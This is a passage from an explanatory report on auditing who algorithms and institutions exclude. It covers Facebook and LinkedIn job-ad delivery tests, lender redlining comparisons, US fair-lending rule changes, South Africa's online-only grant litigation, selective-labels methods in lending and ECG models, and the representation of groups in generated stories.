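| First group | 2,000 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 800 |
| Second group, if fewer qualify | 1,000 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 400 |
| Second group, if fewer see the offer | 2,000 | 40% | 50% | 100% | 400 |
| Second group, if fewer want a loan | 2,000 | 80% | 25% | 100% | 400 |
| Second group, if half expect a refusal | 2,000 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 400 |

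The number of applications is the same in all four cases, and an impact ratio would not distinguish them either, because it counts only applicants. But the right response differs. If fewer people want a loan, nobody has lost anything. If fewer people saw the offer, the lender should change its advertising, but that would do little for people who saw the offer and expected to be refused.

Equal numbers of applications also prove little. If everyone in the second group wanted a loan but only 40 percent saw the offer, 800 would apply, the same number as in the first group, and the other 1,200 would not apply because they never saw the offer.

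### How a platform chooses who sees an ad

An advertiser on Facebook chooses the text, picture, budget and target audience. Facebook's owner, Meta, then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Each time one of them opens the app, software runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

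total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $2 a click for a job ad with a quality score worth 1 cent, and the model predicts that 2 percent of men and 1.8 percent of women will click. The ad is worth 5 cents for a man and 4.6 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 4.8 cents for everybody, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Real rivals vary between auctions, so women usually see the ad less often than men rather than never. The employer didn't ask for this, and the women who miss the ad have no way of knowing it.

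### Paired ads

An outsider can test for this by buying ads, as any customer can:

1. Upload an audience with a known make-up, such as equal numbers of men and women from a public voter file.
2. Create two ads that differ in one element, such as the picture or the employer.
3. Run both at the same time with the same budget, audience and objective, so that rival advertisers and the mix of people online affect both equally.
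4. Compare the share of women among the people who saw each ad, and check whether chance could explain the gap.

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on such tests on Facebook. They targeted their job ads at the same audience, but the ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male in the most extreme case. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 percent Black.

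The researchers also made pictures so transparent that a person would see only a blank white square. Facebook still delivered ads with stereotypically male and female pictures differently, so software must have classified the pictures, and viewers' reactions can't have caused the whole skew. The audience for the same ad also changed with its budget, from over 55 percent male on a very low budget to under 45 percent male on a high one. Some users cost more to reach because more advertisers want them, so a charity could miss them just because its budget is small.

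Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. To rule out that defence, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired ads for the same kind of job at two employers, one with a more male workforce than the other. Anyone in the audience who was qualified for one job was about equally qualified for the other, so a difference in who saw the two ads had to come from something else. The researchers ran each pair on three audiences.

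| Job | More male employer (share of women) | Less male employer (share of women) | Facebook runs with a significant gap | LinkedIn runs with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%) | Netflix (35%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18%) | Reeds Jewelers (62%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

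(The figures for sales associates describe car dealers and jewellers in general, and the Netflix figure covers technical jobs.) On Facebook, the ads' audiences skewed in the same direction as the existing workforce. For example, women made up a larger share of the people who saw the Instacart ad than of those who saw the Domino's ad. The gaps shrank when the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of likely applicants, but at least two of the three runs for each job still had a significant gap.

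The LinkedIn result is less conclusive. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers uploaded only men from half of North Carolina's counties and only women from the other half, and inferred gender from location. In one run, 232 of the 426 views of the Instacart ad with a known location came from women's counties (54.5 percent), compared with 233 of 474 for Domino's (49.2 percent). The test divides the gap by its typical random error:

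z = gap ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1 ÷ 426 + 1 ÷ 474))

Here p is the share of women across both ads, 51.7 percent, so z = 0.053 ÷ 0.033 = 1.6. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could explain the gap. But with so few views, even a real gap of 5 points would usually fall short of the threshold. The single significant LinkedIn run is weak evidence of a real gap, since nine tests of a platform with no gap would produce at least one false alarm 37 percent of the time.

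A paired test gives good evidence that a platform adds skew of its own, but it doesn't measure how many women would have applied if they had seen the ad. It also covers only the platform's users, and just 12 percent of the names the researchers uploaded matched a LinkedIn account.

### Correcting the skew

In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to even out the delivery of housing ads. Its system compares each group's share of an ad's views with the group's share of all ads recently shown to the target audience, and adjusts the advertiser's bids to close the gap. The comparison leaves out anyone who saw no ads on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.

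In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads, each with one copy under this system and one without. Half the pairs tested delivery by race. In all 18, the system cut the imbalance from more than 10 percent of views to less than 10 percent. But ads under the system reached 10 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, the system reduced views both in the group that had seen more of the ad and in the group that had seen less. Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, where it barely changed who saw the test ad.

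The settlement counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. The researchers recommend counting the people reached. They also found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

But splitting the budget can leave out a new group of people. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with an American state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. Google labels users male, female or unknown, and advertisers can't target the unknown group separately. An agency that spends half its money on "men" and half on "women" would therefore exclude everyone labeled unknown. These people tend to leave few traces online, which is associated with being poor, and they may be more likely to be non-binary. The usual audit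 would not reveal their exclusion because it compares only men and women.

In the agency's original campaign to maximise clicks, men accounted for 55.0 percent of the views from users whose gender was known. Corpus and Koenecke tried pairing users of unknown gender with men in some periods and with women in others. This kept the unknown users in the audience but left the men's share at 54.7 percent, a change well within the margin of error. Targeting only users known to be men or women lowered the men's share to 52.2 percent, but it excluded the unknown users and cost more per view.

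Two European equality bodies have also issued non-binding decisions on ad delivery. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by gender, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year.

### Comparing lenders' applications

*Redlining* originally meant refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods, which some lenders marked in red on maps. American regulators now also use the word when lenders avoid applications from minority neighbourhoods. Most mortgage lenders must report the location of the home in each application, so regulators can compare a lender's share of applications from minority neighbourhoods with the share at its *peers*. Peers are often lenders with between half and twice as many applications in the same area.

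Suppose a lender gets 2,000 applications, and 160 of them (8 percent) come from minority neighbourhoods. If its peers get 20 percent of their applications from such neighbourhoods, we would expect the lender to get 400, so it is 240 short. Chance would rarely produce a shortfall of more than about 35. But the result depends heavily on which peers are chosen.

| Comparison lenders | Their share from minority neighbourhoods | Expected for this lender | Shortfall |
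|---|---|---|---|
| All lenders of similar size | 20% | 400 | 240 |
| Banks with branches in the same districts | 14% | 280 | 120 |
| Lenders that specialise in very large loans | 9% | 180 | 20 |

The lender will argue for the last row, where chance could explain the shortfall. That comparison is fair if the lender has always made large loans, but much less fair if it chose its branches or minimum loan to avoid minority customers, because comparing it with lenders that made the same choice would hide the effect. An auditor should publish all three rows and look for other evidence, such as where the lender advertises and what its staff write in emails.

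The Justice Department used such a comparison against City National Bank in Los Angeles. It alleged that from 2017 to 2020 other lenders received more than six times as many applications each year from mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods as City National did. The bank settled in January 2023 for more than $31 million, including at least $29.5 million to subsidise loans in those neighbourhoods. Because the bank settled, no court tested the Department's choice of comparison lenders.

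The method works equally well whether a branch manager or an algorithm decided who would hear about the loans. But a lender can improve its share without helping anyone. If it drew only 640 applications from other neighbourhoods, the same 160 would be 20 percent of its total, so the auditor should check the number as well as the share. If every lender avoids a neighbourhood, none of them will stand out, so the auditor also needs an outside count of the people there who could borrow. The peers' data also omit people who never apply because they expect every lender to refuse them. No comparable public data exist for a $500 loan like the one Ruth needs.

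### Does the law protect people who never apply?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination against an "applicant" for credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also bans statements that would discourage people from applying because of their race or another protected characteristic. In 2020 the CFPB, which regulates consumer lending, sued Townstone, a Chicago mortgage company, under that ban over remarks on its radio show that the agency said would discourage Black borrowers.

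A district court dismissed the case in 2023 because it read the Act as protecting only people who had applied. In July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed that decision and held that the Act also protects prospective applicants. Townstone then settled for $105,000. Under new leadership, the CFPB asked the court in 2025 to cancel the settlement, and the judge refused.

In April 2026 the CFPB narrowed the rule, adopting its 2025 proposal largely as written, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The ban on discouragement now focuses on statements that a lender intends to discriminate, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Creating a negative impression is no longer enough to violate it, and encouraging one group of consumers does not count as discouraging the others.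 A lender that sends friendly leaflets only to white neighbourhoods would therefore be hard to challenge under this part of the rule.

The new rule also removes *disparate impact*, the principle that a policy can be illegal if it harms one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Most of the methods in this section provide evidence of effects, not intentions, so this change makes them less useful against lenders. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) says the principle had been in Regulation B since 1977 and had consistent support from Congress, courts and regulators. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Fair Housing Act is a separate basis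 for claims about mortgages, but not car repair loans.

Neither version of the rule would help Ruth if the leaflet was neutral and she assumed the lender would refuse her. The lender could still test for this kind of deterrence. It could send its usual leaflet to 10,000 randomly chosen households and send another 10,000 a version that says it accepts rent receipts as proof of reliability. Suppose 200 people apply from the first set and 300 from the second. Because both sets were chosen at random, differences in awareness or need can't easily explain the gap, so the new wording must have persuaded about 100 more people to apply.

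### South Africa's online-only grant

The way people have to apply can also exclude them. In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which now pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults with little or no income. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online, and software checks their bank accounts and government databases to decide whether they are poor enough. The campaigning organisations Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged these rules.

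In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the challengers in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Judge Twala found no reasonable justification for making poor people apply only online when applicants for other grants could get help in person. The government had argued that people in rural areas could borrow a phone from a relative or their chief. Twala called the chief's phone irrelevant, since applicants might lack computer skills or a network signal, and ordered the agency that runs the grant to accept applications at its offices.

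He also struck down both automated checks. The bank check treated any deposit as income, so a person who received R700 to pass on to a relative would exceed the R624 monthly limit and lose the grant. The other check used outdated databases, which still listed people as employed or as students after they had stopped being either. A 2021 report cited in the case estimated that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35 percent, were rejected because of such errors. Applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so they could not prove that a database was wrong.

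The agency has no record of the people who couldn't get online, and the fall in applications is probably a poor estimate of their number. Applications fell from 15.8 million in March 2022 to 8.1 million in April, when the new rules began. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) blames the new digital process for the fall in successful applications, but the same rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. After the government raised the limit to R624, applications recovered to 14 million by March 2023, although people still had to apply online. The online-only rule therefore probably explains only a small part of the original fall.

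Comparing applications with the eligible population gives better evidence. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified. Even if all 14 million applicants in March 2023 were eligible, at least 4.3 million eligible people had not applied. The agency approved 8.3 million applications, so at least 10 million eligible people went without the grant. These figures don't show how many of the 4.3 million lacked a phone, had never heard of the grant or didn't want it.

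Low take-up can also reduce the next budget. The Treasury told the court it considered the previous year's spending when it set the grant's budget, which it cut from R36 billion to R33.6 billion for 2024/25. Twala rejected the argument that past underspending showed the money was sufficient, because the barriers had kept spending down. He concluded that the government had used the barriers to save money. The Treasury said they were meant to prevent fraud and payments to people who didn't qualify.

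The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. The government's lawyers said that replacing the automated process with human decisions for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. They said people who struggle online could use self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. The campaigners' lawyer replied that the online system could stay, with offices as an extra option for the minority who can't use it. The Treasury estimated that the campaigners' changes would cost up to R139 billion a year, but that figure comes from raising the grant and the income limit, not from opening offices to applicants.

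The court had still not ruled by November 25, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the case was also delaying a policy to replace the grant. About 8 million people were receiving the grant. To learn how many others the online-only rule keeps out, the government could accept applications at offices in randomly chosen districts first and count how many more eligible people apply there than elsewhere.

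## How would the people who were turned away have fared?

If the lender refuses Ruth, an auditor can find her in its records, but nobody knows whether she would have repaid. This problem, called *selective labels*, also affects defendants whom a judge detains and patients whom a doctor doesn't test. Without the missing outcomes, an auditor can't tell whether a lender is turning away bad risks or good customers.

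### What the records prove without assumptions

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts 600 of them, and 540 repay. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the repayment rate for all applicants is 54 percent (540 ÷ 1,000). If all 400 would have repaid, it is 94 percent (940 ÷ 1,000). Economists call these limits *bounds* and often trace the approach to work by Charles Manski in 1989. The range is 40 percentage points wide because the lender refused 40 percent of applicants, and data on more applicants would not narrow it if the refusal rate stayed the same.

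An auditor can also calculate bounds for equal opportunity. Suppose the lender accepts only 300 of 1,000 applicants from a second group, and 270 of them repay.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 1,000 applicants | 600 | 300 |
| Repaid | 540 | 270 |
| Repayment rate for all applicants | 54–94% | 27–97% |
| Share of creditworthy applicants accepted | 57–100% | 28–100% |

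The lender may have accepted every creditworthy person in both groups, or turned away most of those in the second. In either case, it would seem perfectly fair to an auditor who looked only at accepted applicants, because everyone known to have repaid is someone it accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that a lender's own decisions always pass the equal-opportunity test when the auditor measures them this way.

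Bounds this wide can still settle some comparisons. Suppose loan officers lent to 60 of 100 renters with short credit files, and 55 repaid. The lender wants to use a model that would refuse all 100. The model looks best if the other 40 would all have defaulted. Even then, refusing everyone would be wrong about 55 people, compared with 45 for accepting everyone. Accepting everyone is therefore more accurate, whatever the 40 would have done.

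Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, turn this reasoning into a general test. They fill in each missing outcome with the current model's prediction, then look for another rule that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap in acceptance rates. They prove that any such rule beats the current model for every possible set of missing outcomes. The test could matter in court, because American employment law forbids a hiring procedure that harms one group if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well.

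The test treats lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid as equally bad mistakes, but a lender usually loses far more from a default. It also needs some repayments and some defaults from every type of applicant, so it can't help people whom nobody has ever accepted. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied it to real data.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

Lenders usually want one number instead of a range. They can get one through *reject inference*, which means estimating how many refused applicants would have repaid, usually from the records of accepted ones. Suppose the 600 accepted applicants were 300 people with high scores, of whom 95 percent repaid, and 300 with middling scores, of whom 85 percent did. The lender refused another 100 people with middling scores and all 300 with low scores. It could continue the pattern and assume 75 percent of low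 scorers would have repaid. Or it could assume refused people were riskier than their scores suggest, as a method called *parcelling* does.

| Assumption about the 400 refused applicants | Would have repaid | Rate for all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the pattern in the scores | 310 | 85% |
| They default twice as often as the pattern suggests | 220 | 76% |
| They all default | 0 | 54% |

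The lender's file doesn't show whether "twice" is the right multiplier. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), when outcomes are not missing at random, reject inference relies entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024) could test this because the online lender Monedo had approved some loans at random. They built scorecards with different methods, used each one to rank the randomly approved borrowers, and measured the average default rate among those it would have accepted.

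| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Default rate among accepted |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 22.1% |

The best method prevented fewer than two defaults per 100 loans. Counting every refused applicant as a defaulter did worst, probably because Monedo accepted only 20 to 40 percent of applicants and so must have refused many who would have repaid. The researchers gained more by using predicted outcomes to *evaluate* a scorecard. Estimates of its default rate based on accepted customers alone were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. Adding the refused applicants, with outcomes drawn at random according to their predicted risk, cut the error to 1.3 points.

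A method that James Heckman published in 1979 models acceptance and repayment together to try to account for information that loan officers had but did not record. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, Heckman's method beat their own only when staff had overruled the scorecard on more than 20 percent of applications.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes another approach, for cases where experts agree because of their expertise. If every loan officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the developer records those applicants as defaulting. Assuming that agreement comes from expertise is dangerous in an audit of exclusion, because if all the officers were prejudiced against renters, their shared prejudice would enter the data as evidence that renters default.

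Predicted outcomes can also help a lender find a fairer model. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, searched among all the models about as accurate as an existing credit score and found one with smaller gaps between groups. They measured those gaps across all applicants, including refused ones. This again assumes that the recorded data explain the refusals.

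### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Sometimes cases have already been assigned at random, as they would be in an experiment. If a lender assigns applications to its loan officers at random, each officer sees a similar mix of applicants, and a lenient officer will accept some whom a strict one would refuse.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
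| Accepted | 600 | 800 |
| Repaid | 540 | 680 |
| Repayment rate for all applicants | 54–94% | 68–88% |

Both ranges describe the same mix of applicants, so the true rate must be between 68 and 88 percent. The auditor has halved the uncertainty without assuming anything about the people both officers refused.

The auditor can also learn about borderline applicants by assuming that the lenient officer accepted everyone whom the strict officer would have accepted. The lenient officer made 200 more loans and got 140 more repayments, so under this assumption 70 percent of the borderline applicants repaid, compared with 90 percent of the strict officer's customers.

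In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency to compare algorithms with judges who decide on bail, and found that algorithms could outperform some judges. Their method, called *contraction*, starts with the people whom the most lenient decision-maker accepted. In the lending example, a model would drop the 200 people it rates riskiest from the lenient officer's 800 borrowers, leaving as many loans as the strict officer made. If 30 of the remaining 600 defaulted, compared with 60 of the strict officer's customers, the model would have halved the number of defaults. But contraction can't evaluate a model that would accept people whom even the lenient officer refused, and auditors studying exclusion most need to know about those people.

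Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out when the same data give an exact answer for everybody:

repayment rate = difference in repayments ÷ difference in acceptances = 140 ÷ 200 = 70%

This is the rate for all applicants, not just the borderline ones, if how much the choice of officer affects a person's chance of acceptance is unrelated to that person's chance of repaying. This condition needs to hold only among people with the same recorded characteristics. Even so, it is hard to believe if the officers are competent, because they would all accept the obviously sound applicants, and the choice of officer would matter mostly for the doubtful ones. Chen and colleagues themselves call the assumptions overly strong, and derive bounds for cases where the assumptions fail.

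Even the estimate for borderline applicants can be wrong if officers read evidence differently, a problem that *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses for courts. Suppose the strict officer trusts rent receipts and the lenient one ignores them. The lenient officer refuses 100 renters whom the strict one would accept, and all 100 would have repaid. Of the lenient officer's 800 loans, the strict officer would also have made 500, and 440 of those were repaid. Of the other 300, 240 were repaid. The true repayment rate among those 300 is therefore 80 percent, but the simple subtraction still gives 70 percent.

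The comparison also fails if applicants can choose their officer, because the lenient one may attract weaker applicants. A lender that leaves every decision to one model with one cut-off can't make the comparison at all, because it has no lenient officer.

### When refusals shape the next model

Retraining a lending model every few months can make its mistakes worse, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In a version of their example, 10 percent of applicants are owners, 90 percent are renters, and all of them would repay. The first model accepts only owners, and the lender retrains it on their repayments. This very simple model can raise the predicted chance of repayment for owners only by lowering it for renters, so each round of retraining lowers the prediction for renters further. Because the lender never lends to renters, it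 never gets the data that would correct the error.

One remedy is to give each refused applicant a range of possible repayment rates and train the model for the worst case within it. The ranges are estimated from similar people the lender accepted at some point. Suppose 80 percent of people with a credit score of 600 repay, and a ten-point difference in score never changes the repayment rate by more than one percentage point. The rate for people with a score of 550 must be between 75 and 85 percent. In a simulation based on American credit scores, the average range for refused applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points, and the model stayed closer than the alternatives to a model trained on everyone's outcomes.

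The weak point is the limit on how fast repayment can change with the score, which the main simulation assumed the lender knew. In practice, a lender can't tell from accepted customers whether repayment drops sharply just below the cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried estimating the limit from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

The same researchers studied fairness over time in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, where the lender fills in missing outcomes with predictions. They prove that errors in those predictions distort the gap in repayment rates between groups as follows:

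measured gap = true gap + (refusal rate × prediction error in one group) − (refusal rate × prediction error in the other)

Suppose 80 percent of each group would repay, and the predictions understate the repayment rate among refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups. If the lender refuses 20 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, the measured rates are 78 and 75 percent. The second group looks less creditworthy only because the lender relied on predictions for more of its members.

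The researchers' training method rewards a lender both for closing the measured gap and for accepting enough varied people to keep its predictions reliable. In simulated lending, four standard methods left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points between groups in the share of creditworthy people accepted, while the new method left a gap of 3 points. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money and ended with about 1,625 under the standard methods, but only 1,246 under the new one. In a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was equally qualified groups, no method met the fairness target of 5 points. The theory also requires that everyone the lender might refuse has had some chance of acceptance.

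### Accepting a random few

A lender can give that chance to a random sample of the people it refused. Suppose it lends to 40 of the 400 refused applicants, and 26 repay. That 65 percent repayment rate suggests that about 260 of the 400 would have repaid, which would make the rate for all 1,000 applicants about 80 percent. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the range narrows from 54–94 percent to 74–86 percent. This method requires no assumption about why the lender refused anyone. If each loan is $500 and the defaulters pay nothing back, the 14 defaults cost the lender $7,000.

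How much a lender loses by making loans without screening depends on how well it was already choosing borrowers. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 customers to whom the German lender Kreditech gave loans without scoring them. These customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those who had passed the usual screening.

A lottery can cost less if it favours people near the cut-off. Insurers have a similar problem, because they learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who always investigate the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud, and recommends choosing claims at random with odds proportional to their predicted risk. A lender could accept 15 percent of the 200 refused applicants closest to the cut-off and 5 percent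 of the other 200. It would still make 40 loans, probably with fewer defaults, but it would have only ten people from whom to learn about the weaker half.

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) ran such a lottery with a South African lender that rejected half of its new applicants. Loan officers first sorted the rejected applications into hopeless and marginal. A computer then randomly displayed "approve" or "still reject" for some of the marginal ones. The sample was 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*. The typical loan was $127 for four months, at about 200 percent interest a year.

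The researchers studied the effects of refusal as well as repayment, sending interviewers to visit both groups six to twelve months later. People whom the computer had approved were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, but they also reported more stress. The people it rejected had not simply borrowed elsewhere. One to two years after the experiment, the approved group was more likely to have a credit score, and its scores were no worse. The extra loans also seem to have made money, though much less than the lender's ordinary ones. By the comparison test, then, refusal harmed these applicants on average, even though the loans carried an interest rate that many people would call predatory.

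The result doesn't extend to applicants the officers considered hopeless, because the lottery excluded them. When told to approve an applicant, the officers did so only 53 percent of the time, because their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. The two groups can still be compared, because the computer formed them at random. But the repayment rate covers only the people the officers accepted, who were probably the safer ones, so it also has a selective-labels problem.

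Lending to someone who will probably struggle to repay can leave her with debt collectors and a worse credit record. But every refusal also risks harming someone, and a lender that never tests its refusals will keep making the same mistakes. Granting small loans by lottery to people near the cut-off seems defensible if the lender bears most of the cost. It could waive late fees and keep defaults on these trial loans out of borrowers' credit records. It should not announce these protections beforehand, because fewer people might then repay and the experiment would underestimate how many would repay an ordinary loan.

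Consent is more awkward, because the South African lender told neither group that chance had played a part in its decision. Telling all applicants that the lender sometimes approves loans at random would be more honest, and it would not reveal which loans those were.

Bail is harder because a released defendant may hurt someone who never agreed to take part. Randomly detaining people whom a judge would have freed would be indefensible. Comparing strict and lenient judges is easier to justify because it uses decisions the courts have already made.

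### Testing patients whom a tool did not flag

Doctors who evaluate a diagnostic test have to allow for *verification bias*, because patients with a positive result are more likely than others to get the definitive examination. A review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54 percent of them, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

Suppose an AI tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and doctors find that 80 of the 100 are ill. They also examine 90 of the 900 unflagged patients, chosen at random, and find two more who are ill. The tool's *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it flags. Among the examined patients, it seems to be 98 percent (80 of 82). But the doctors examined only one in ten of the unflagged patients, so the two they found represent about 20. The tool's sensitivity is therefore about 80 percent (80 of about 100).

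Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. It moves the estimate of the tool's *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, in the other direction. The estimate rises from 81 percent among examined patients (88 of 108) to about 98 percent overall (880 of 900).

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the two missed cases.

| Ill patients found among the 90 | Estimated ill among the 900 | Corrected sensitivity |
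|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 89% |
| 2 | 20 | 80% |
| 3 | 30 | 73% |
| 4 | 40 | 67% |

Given the role of chance, two cases in 90 are consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 53 to 97 percent. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, warn that screening studies often have this weakness. In their simulations, a study of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10 percent was about as precise as a fully verified study of only 100. They describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent because it had found no missed cases, when a single one would have lowered the figure to 70 percent. A hospital should therefore report how many missed cases its estimate depends on, and examine more unflagged patients if there are only a few.

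The correction also assumes that nothing except the tool's result affected who got the examination. If doctors had picked the 90 patients with the worst symptoms and found nine who were ill, multiplying by ten would give 90 missed cases, even though the other 810 patients might all be healthy. Choosing patients at random avoids this, but it isn't always acceptable. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that giving everyone the same definitive test may be clinically or ethically inappropriate. Threading a tube into a healthy person's heart, for example, is harder to justify than a blood test. Doctors can instead follow untested patients for a while and see who falls ill.

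### Heart-attack predictions that reverse

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* used that kind of follow-up. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer trained three AI models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The training data came from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, and the models learned to predict who would then need a stent or bypass surgery.

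The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it. A coin toss scores 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. For patients who were not catheterized, the researchers checked who died or had another serious cardiac event within 30 days. The models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 for this group, worse than a coin toss, so patients they ranked as safer tended to have more of these events.

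An invented example shows how this can happen. Some heart disease doesn't show up on an ECG, so doctors also consider symptoms that aren't in the model's data. They send patients with normal ECGs for testing only if their symptoms are alarming.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 20 (2%) | 200 (20%) |
| Tested | 25 | 500 |
| Ill, among those tested | 18 (72%) | 180 (36%) |
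| Ill, among those not tested | 2 of 975 (0.2%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |

A model trained on tested patients will learn that a normal ECG signals twice the risk of an abnormal one. That is true of those patients, but among untested patients an abnormal ECG signals about 20 times the risk of a normal one. In the researchers' simulation, reweighting by the ECG alone did not prevent this reversal, but reweighting worked when it also included the extra information doctors had used. Hospitals often don't record that information.

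To check this explanation, the researchers trained separate models for different heart conditions on data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, and applied them to the untested emergency patients. A model for completely blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, still worked. Of the tenth of patients with the lowest scores, 2.7 percent had a serious event, compared with 30.5 percent of the tenth with the highest. A model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, ranked patients in the wrong order, with a rate of 34.3 percent among those with the lowest scores and 5.7 percent among those with the highest.

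Serious events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis. Some untested patients had them for other reasons, and some missed heart disease did not cause one within 30 days. Nearly 13 percent of untested visits led to such an event, so this group probably included very sick people whose doctors had decided against an invasive test. The exact scores may therefore be a poor guide to how many diagnoses the models would miss. But the contrast between the two conditions fits the explanation well, and a hospital that had checked the models only on catheterized patients would have seen no sign of the problem.

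## How can evaluators tell whom a language or image model leaves out?

A hospital can examine the patients its model did not flag, because it has their names. Evaluators of a model that writes stories or draws pictures have no such list of the people it leaves out. If a teacher asks a chatbot for a story about an office cleaner who is saving money, the model fills in the cleaner's name, age and background. Each story may be kind and well written, so an evaluator can discover that a group is missing only by collecting many stories and counting who appears in them. Tests for offensive sentences will not detect the omission, because the model has written no sentences about the missing group.

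### The representation ratio

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, measure omission with the *representation ratio*:

representation ratio = group's share of generated characters ÷ group's share of a reference population

If 40 of 1,000 characters come from a group that makes up 12 percent of the population, the ratio of the group's share of characters to its share of the population is 4 ÷ 12, or one third. Chance can't explain this gap, because a model that drew characters at random from the population would produce about 120 from this group, and rarely fewer than 100. But if the same model drew only ten characters, it would leave the group out entirely 28 percent of the time (0.88^10), so a group's absence from a few stories is weak evidence that a model underrepresents it.

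New prompts add more evidence than extra stories from the same prompt, because models repeat themselves. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 of the 66 stories Google's Gemini wrote about older adults had a protagonist named Arthur.

The ratio also depends on the reference population. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* that only 5 percent of American lawyers are Black. If 40 of 1,000 generated pictures of lawyers show a Black person, that share is 4 percent, which is close to the share in the profession.

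| Reference population | Black share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
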